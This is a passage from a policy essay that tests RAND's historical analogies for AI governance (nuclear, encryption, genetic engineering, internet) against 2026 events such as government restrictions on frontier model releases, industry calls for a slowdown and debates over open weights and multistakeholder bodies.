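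Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are much closer to the encryption case. Nobody can recall the copies, and US export rules generally exempt software that is already widely available, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are some months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, restricting a dangerous closed model would delay public access to something similar by months. That delay could still be useful, for instance to repair software before attackers have equally good tools. But the June order also took the models away from defenders, which security experts complained about in an open letter cited by EFF. Controls on chips can slow the training of later open-weight models, but they do little about those already in circulation.

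### Genetic engineering

In the early 1970s scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some feared that altered microbes might escape and cause cancer in people, so leading researchers stopped their own experiments and asked the National Academy of Sciences for guidance. A small committee recommended a voluntary worldwide pause on certain experiments. Academic and industrial laboratories all observed it, according to Paul Berg, a biochemist who helped lead the effort and so was not a neutral witness.

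About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to decide whether and how the research should resume. Most were scientists, including five from the Soviet Union, but lawyers, journalists and officials also took part. They agreed that it should resume under specific restrictions, and US guidelines soon reflected their recommendations.

The same approach failed with CRISPR-Cas9, a precise method of editing genes that researchers had developed by 2013. It made germline editing possible in humans, which means altering embryos in ways that their descendants would inherit. Scientists called for a moratorium in 2015, but in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited to resist HIV. Other researchers had known about the work and had not stopped it. A court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Berg and others called for a worldwide moratorium in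 2019, but this time many leading scientists objected. Later reports from the National Academies and the World Health Organization set out conditions for clinical use and did not strictly recommend a moratorium.

Vermeer explains the difference by the size of the community and the kind of question it faced. At Asilomar, a fairly small group discussed whether particular experiments were safe, which was a technical problem that containment measures could address. Germline editing involved more people, more money and a disagreement about whether anyone should alter future generations at all, which no laboratory precaution could settle. The explanation is convincing, but these factors all differed at once, so it is impossible to tell from the two episodes which mattered most. It also explains the dispute of 2019 better than the births of 2018, since one person willing to break the rules can act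 against even a broad consensus.

### Pausing AI

Vermeer concludes from this history that a pause in AI research is unlikely to succeed without agreement about the risks. His example is the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked for a pause of at least six months. He writes that developers promptly ignored it, including many who had written or signed it. He allows that a serious incident might change opinions, but even then a pause may need trusted organisations to turn agreement into rules.

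By 2026 the AI companies themselves were discussing a slowdown. In July, Fortune (2026) reported on a statement that urged Washington to support international work on tools to help the world "pace" AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) reported that on 12 September, within nine hours of one another, the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development. An Anthropic researcher had recently resigned, warning of the danger to humanity.

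Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had the most detailed plan. He wanted outside evaluators to have offices, badges and laptops inside the leading companies, and Anthropic and OpenAI agreed, according to Huamani's *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Sacks dismissed the plan as regulatory capture, meaning the companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

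This is much more agreement than the 2023 letter achieved, but it still falls short of Asilomar. The geneticists stopped work before they negotiated, whereas the AI companies' proposals depend on their rivals and, to some extent, governments joining in. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists domestic and foreign competition, the pursuit of profit and President Trump's opposition as obstacles. The companies also face a legal obstacle that the academic geneticists of the 1970s, who had no paying subscribers, did not. Within days of the September statements, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating a slowdown at their subscribers' expense (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

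There are far fewer companies at the frontier of AI than there were participants at Asilomar, so a small community is evidently not enough. The geneticists could all stop at once and lose little except time, but an AI company that stops alone could lose customers and investors to competitors.

### Early recognition of danger

In all three cases, influential people saw a serious danger before the technology was widely used. The physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to keep fission research secret before anyone had built a bomb, according to one of the studies in Hatz's review. The NSA objected to academic cryptography while its commercial use was still small, and geneticists halted their experiments over harm that was still hypothetical. The early warnings about computer security gave nobody a comparable reason to restrict the internet.

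Governments and scientists stepped in because they saw a danger early, but this does not explain whether they succeeded. The NSA acted early, and its encryption policy still collapsed. One reason may be that it was mainly protecting its own ability to gather intelligence, a concern few banks or software companies shared. By contrast, a nuclear war or an escaped microbe would have threatened everyone, including the people making the rules.

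## When the internet model would suit AI, and whether AI meets the conditions

Vermeer ends his study with three scenarios for AI and matches each to one of his historical cases. In the first, AI could cause serious and widespread harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, has important military uses and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. Elements of nuclear governance may then be useful, perhaps including an IAEA for AI. He adds that such a body should assure other countries that they can share the benefits without building their own research infrastructure.

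In the second scenario, AI poses minimal risks, and the internet is the model for governing it. In the third, AI is dangerous but newcomers can develop it cheaply. Governments might be tempted to act as aggressively as they did over encryption, but RAND's study advises against it. The study prefers an approach closer to the one taken with genetic engineering, in which trusted bodies such as the National Academies help developers agree on rules, though it acknowledges that developers may never agree on ethical questions.

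### A combination the scenarios leave out

The scenarios depend mainly on whether the risk is serious, whether developers face high barriers to entry, and whether there are physical assets to control. Answering yes or no to each gives eight combinations.

| Serious risk | High barriers | Controllable physical assets | Suggested model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Nuclear technology |
| Yes | Yes | No | None |
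| Yes | No | Yes | Genetic engineering |
| Yes | No | No | Genetic engineering |
| No | Yes | Yes | Internet |
| No | Yes | No | Internet |
| No | No | Yes | Internet |
| No | No | No | Internet |

Vermeer does not discuss AI that is dangerous and costly to develop but has no physical asset to control, such as a model that took rare specialists years to design but ran on ordinary computers. He comes closest when he says that the nuclear model would be less applicable if AI had no counterpart to nuclear materials, but he does not suggest an alternative.

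He could reply that the case is unlikely, since he thinks governments can nearly always find something physical to control. But then the physical-asset condition in his first scenario would exclude almost no AI.

High costs would help in the missing case, because a government could supervise the few organisations able to build such a model. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic worked this way, acting on a company rather than on chips, but the law behind it is unsettled. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain* explains that export controls traditionally apply when an item moves from one country to another. Foreign customers, however, use models that stay on American servers. Rozenshtein notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, because the controls had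 not traditionally covered it.

The scenarios also include no threshold for serious risk. Vermeer admits in a footnote that the features of his first scenario could describe automated vehicles, yet few people would propose governing them through an agency like the IAEA.

### The conditions for the internet model

Vermeer's second scenario sets three conditions:

- AI poses minimal risk to human safety and government interests.
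- Any military use matters little to how people should govern it.
- Private communities can form broadly enough to govern by consensus.

All three presuppose that developers can separate low-risk AI from the rest.

Vermeer also says that people who want to govern AI as the internet was governed would need to explain how openness would deal with the serious risks that worry others, and how the model would work with rivals and adversaries who do not share its norms. He suspects that international competition may be the greatest source of risk from AI. Internet engineers could disagree about a protocol and still want their networks to connect, but companies or countries in a race have no such common aim.

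Under this model, government would still fund promising approaches that lack commercial backing, keep research going when private investment falls, and protect the public on matters such as privacy and biased decisions. Otherwise, it would ideally leave the rules to private bodies.

### Risk and military use in 2026

Frontier models do not meet the first condition. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, it considered existing safeguards inadequate and gave only a handful of organisations access. Less than three months later it released Fable 5, a public version that blocks help with hacking infrastructure and with sensitive biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A company may gain publicity by describing its product as dangerously powerful, but it gives up revenue by withholding that product from most customers.

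The US government also became involved in deciding when companies could release models. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework for frontier models but expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department issued its order against Anthropic. OpenAI had planned an open launch for its new GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it limited the model to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a wider release in July. Officials reportedly completed the framework in August but did not publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, describes these events and concludes that the scheme is voluntary in name only.

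The framework was still secret in October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered. Adam Conner wrote both pieces, and the Center for American Progress is a progressive think tank critical of Trump. But *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also describes the system as involuntary licensing in practice. Axios' *AI+ Government* called it a "shadow AI policy" of intervening in individual companies without clear rules.

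These interventions are weaker evidence of danger than they first appear. Rozenshtein points out that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order against Anthropic, which the Pentagon was already fighting in court. Hostility to Anthropic may therefore partly explain the order, though not the request to OpenAI. But Vermeer's condition covers government interests as well as safety, and officials who decide when a company may release a model evidently think those interests are at stake, so frontier models would fail the condition even if the officials had exaggerated the danger.

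In 2026 military needs were already affecting how Washington treated an AI company. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic arose from negotiations over a contract to supply AI for classified systems, and OpenAI signed a contract for similar work, according to the Center for American Progress. The Defense Department then tried to label Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. The department had also sponsored the internet, but it let researchers and companies develop the technology for everyone else.

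### Separating safe from dangerous AI

The internet model might still suit less dangerous AI if developers could separate it from more dangerous AI. Anthropic's latest releases show how difficult that is. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as "the same underlying model". Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone. Organisations that want Mythos for cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply through a verification programme.

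Vermeer's advice assumes that people can separate AI research and development into categories with different risks. Here the research and development were shared, and Anthropic separated only the users and what the model would do for them. This could still be enough to apply different rules, just as a pharmacy sells some medicines over the counter and others on prescription. But it works only if the safeguards hold, which was the point in dispute in June, and if the company keeps the weights private. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control once they publish a model's weights. Anyone with a copy could then retrain it to weaken the safeguards.

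Publishing a model's weights also changes its place in the grid. A frontier model is expensive to train but costs almost nothing to download, so publication could immediately move a dangerous model from the nuclear row to a genetic engineering row.

Some AI, such as a small model that only transcribes speech or translates menus, has little to offer an attacker. The internet model could suit these products well, though they also have the least need for a new system of governance.

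### Standards and consensus

Companies follow internet standards because they need their products to be compatible, but Chris McElroy, a veteran of internet governance working groups, doubts that AI companies have the same incentive. In CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*, he asks whether technical governance is relevant if OpenAI, Google and Meta do not need their models to work together. A chatbot can serve millions of people without exchanging data with a competitor's chatbot.

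AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software, create a need for common standards. In 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a shared way for AI systems to connect to outside tools and data. In December 2025 it handed the protocol to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which it had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block under the non-profit Linux Foundation. As with the early internet, competitors maintain a common technical standard because each benefits from it.

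Pielemeier, Hickok and Kakkar (2026) write in *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that work on AI standards is also spreading across many other organisations, most of which helped to set internet standards. So some private communities are capable of governing how AI systems connect. But connection standards, such as a protocol that lets an agent read a calendar, do not settle whether the model behind the agent is safe to release.

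Consensus on safety is harder to reach, and the internet's way of testing ideas may not suit it. Internet engineers prized "running code", meaning they trusted designs that people had built and tried, but McElroy points out that running an AI system can cause immediate harm. Some company leaders also do not want to rely on private agreement. Rozenshtein reports that, shortly before the June order, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable. Amodei also wanted protection against arbitrary or politically motivated decisions.

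### Who paid first

The early internet also had a public sponsor that frontier AI lacks. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, argues that the state invested in the internet while private capital waited to see whether it would be profitable. In AI, companies saw the commercial potential early. They already had the data and software talent, and later gained the computing power. According to Stanford University's AI Index, which Kim cites, nearly 90 percent of notable models released in 2024 came from industry. In Kim's view, governments have lost influence over the technology and knowledge of where it is heading.

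Kim gives the state too much credit for the internet's design, since researchers working under government contracts settled the protocols largely among themselves. But public money did give officials influence, as when the National Science Foundation used its funding to create a commercial market in networks. Vermeer's model is harder to apply to AI because the private sector already has a larger role than it had in the early internet, and a government that funds and facilitates has little to offer companies that can raise the money elsewhere. That role still makes sense for work that markets neglect.

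The order against Anthropic came two months after Kim's article and weakens part of the argument, because Washington stopped a model within hours without having funded its development. But the order was a crude form of control that gave officials no say in how Anthropic built the model.

Kim proposes a different precedent, the regulation of genetically modified crops in the 1990s. Governments decided which organisms could enter the food supply, how to assess the risks and who had to demonstrate safety beforehand, rather than building rival research programmes. Kim suggests setting conditions for using AI in public services and critical infrastructure, and for automated decisions about jobs, credit and benefits. This would be much stricter than the internet model, under which people could generally launch a new service without first proving it safe.

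### The case for openness

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, signed by more than 1,800 people, accepts that people can abuse open models, but argues that they can abuse closed ones too and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. It says openness would help independent researchers study harms, give regulators better tools for monitoring AI, and make it easier for new developers to compete. It also warns that hasty regulation can concentrate power.

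Events in 2026 support the warning about power. Officials and a few companies decided in private who could use GPT-5.6 first. The Center for American Progress fears that a president could use such an arrangement to give one political party early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other. Its example is hypothetical, but the public cannot rule it out because the framework is secret.

The safety argument is less convincing for the most dangerous models, because researchers can examine a model under controlled access, whereas publishing the weights gives it to everyone permanently. Lower barriers to entry are good for competition, but they also allow many developers, rather than a few, to build a dangerous technology. The signatories also do not address Vermeer's question about rivals who reject their norms. They disagreed among themselves about how developers should release open-source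 AI, so the statement does not commit them to publishing every model.

*White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the free-market think tank the American Enterprise Institute, defends private-sector-led governance without relying on openness. It argues that practitioners should develop industry standards and refine them through experience, while a licensing system could protect established companies from newcomers. It accepts that the risks are real and that this process would be slow and messy. Learning from experience works well when people can survive and correct their mistakes, as they usually could on the early internet. The two sides disagree mainly about whether this is true of frontier AI.

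### Governing applications instead

Milton Mueller of Georgia Tech opposes governing AI as a single thing and would regulate specific applications instead. *Rethinking AI Governance* (Mueller, 2024) describes what people call AI as a range of applications that depend on data, software, networks and computing devices. It argues that every policy problem now attributed to AI had already arisen with the internet and other forms of computing. According to another abstract of this work, Mueller examines five proposals for governing AI and concludes that they would require control of all four components, or in effect of all distributed computing. According to a summary of *The Myth of AGI*, he also argues that fears of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-like abilities, rest on three related fallacies.

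His approach has clear advantages for hiring, lending or medical diagnosis, where regulators already know the field and can judge the harm. It also avoids Vermeer's problem of deciding what AI as a whole is like. It works less well for a general ability such as finding flaws in software, because people can use the same model to repair a system or attack it, and a regulator may not be able to tell which until after an attack.

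The June order also shows that a government can restrict one model without controlling all computing. Open-weight models fit Mueller's argument better. Mark Datysgeld, replying to McElroy on CircleID, wrote that existing open models could perform many legal and illegal tasks on a consumer graphics card, and that governments could stop this only by monitoring people's own devices. He cited no tests, but if he is right, controlling these models would require the control of computing that Mueller fears.

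### Multistakeholder governance for AI

Other writers want AI governance to copy the internet's broad participation rather than its private leadership. Komaitis (2023), in *Why Internet Governance Must Inform AI Governance*, drew three lessons: include many kinds of participants, involve poorer countries from the start, and give civil society a voice to balance commercial and state interests. Pielemeier and colleagues developed the case in July 2026, days before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They credit the World Summit on the Information Society with bringing in civil society and linking digital policy to development, and they think it was wise to avoid a treaty and central control of standards. They concede that the process produced few tangible results and lacked effective accountability.

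This proposal does not require AI to be low-risk. People could reasonably want a say in a technology because it is dangerous, and governments would help make the decisions. Vermeer's conditions apply to private-sector-led governance, so they do not count against a multistakeholder approach. The weakness of this approach is that a forum without binding powers cannot stop an AI release or settle an urgent dispute.

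Supporters also disagree about how much of the internet's experience applies. The Internet Governance Forum session *Applying Two Decades of Multistakeholder Governance to AI* (2025) asked how the two fields differ in the expertise they need and the people they affect. At another session, described in Digital Watch's *Bridging Internet AI Governance From Theory to Practice*, Renata Mielli of Brazil's internet steering committee suggested that interoperability could carry over to AI. She was less sure about net neutrality, the principle that networks should treat all traffic equally, because AI systems are not neutral. Several participants contrasted the concentration of the AI market with the internet's decentralised design.

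Critics of the comparison point out a more basic difference, which is that AI has no equivalent of the domain name system's root, the master list at its top. Everyone needs to use the same root, or the same address could lead to different places, and ICANN's authority comes from that need. Datysgeld notes that people can copy an open AI model, retrain it and ignore any central policy. Charles Mok, who was serving on ICANN's nominating committee when he wrote CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*, adds that fees from domain names pay for ICANN's work and help more people take part. He also notes that many people wanted one internet, whereas most governments want a choice of AI systems and some want their own. An AI body would therefore need another source of money and authority, probably law or control over chips.

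Sophia Bekele goes further and argues that ICANN failed even in its narrow task. In CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*, she cites more than a dozen formal complaints brought against ICANN since 2012. Her own company, which wanted to run .africa, won a ruling that ICANN's board had broken its bylaws, but a procedural rule kept her later evidence from going to trial. Another applicant won its case and $235,000 in fees, yet ICANN still refused its applications. Bekele has an obvious interest in the subject, and complaints from aggrieved applicants are weak evidence of how ICANN treats everyone else. Still, the cases raise a practical problem for any AI body modelled on ICANN, because a right to complain is of little use if winning doesn't change the outcome.

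Mok replied that he did not see ICANN as a model for AI either. He claims only that civil society had a place in internet governance from the beginning and has had a much smaller one in AI.

### Whether anyone can know the risk in advance

Even a low-risk classification is less reliable than Vermeer's scenarios suggest. He says the internet's dangers to physical safety became apparent only long after its design, so officials applying his test in the 1970s would probably have approved the internet. AI developers are looking for such dangers from the start, but the answers have not been stable. In April 2026, Anthropic considered Mythos too dangerous to release to the public, but on 9 June it thought a version with safeguards was acceptable. The Commerce Department disagreed three days later, then dropped its objection the same month.

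Kim says one reason for this uncertainty is that frontier companies train larger models and then find out what they can do. A judgement made at release can also go out of date, because users can extend a model's abilities by connecting it to other software. If testing finds that an AI model poses minimal risk, that finding is therefore provisional, and officials cannot rely on it when they choose a system of governance years ahead.

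The possible mistakes also differ in how easily officials can reverse them. If they wrongly restrict a safe model, its users lose access until someone corrects the error, which took less than three weeks in June. If they wrongly approve a dangerous open-weight model, nobody can recall the copies. This is an extreme form of the Collingridge dilemma, and it suggests a condition that Vermeer does not state, which is that the internet model suits AI best where people can reverse a decision. Technical standards and services that a company can withdraw would meet this condition more easily than published weights. The United States took a similar precaution with the domain name system when it kept its veto for 18 years after handing the daily work to ICANN.
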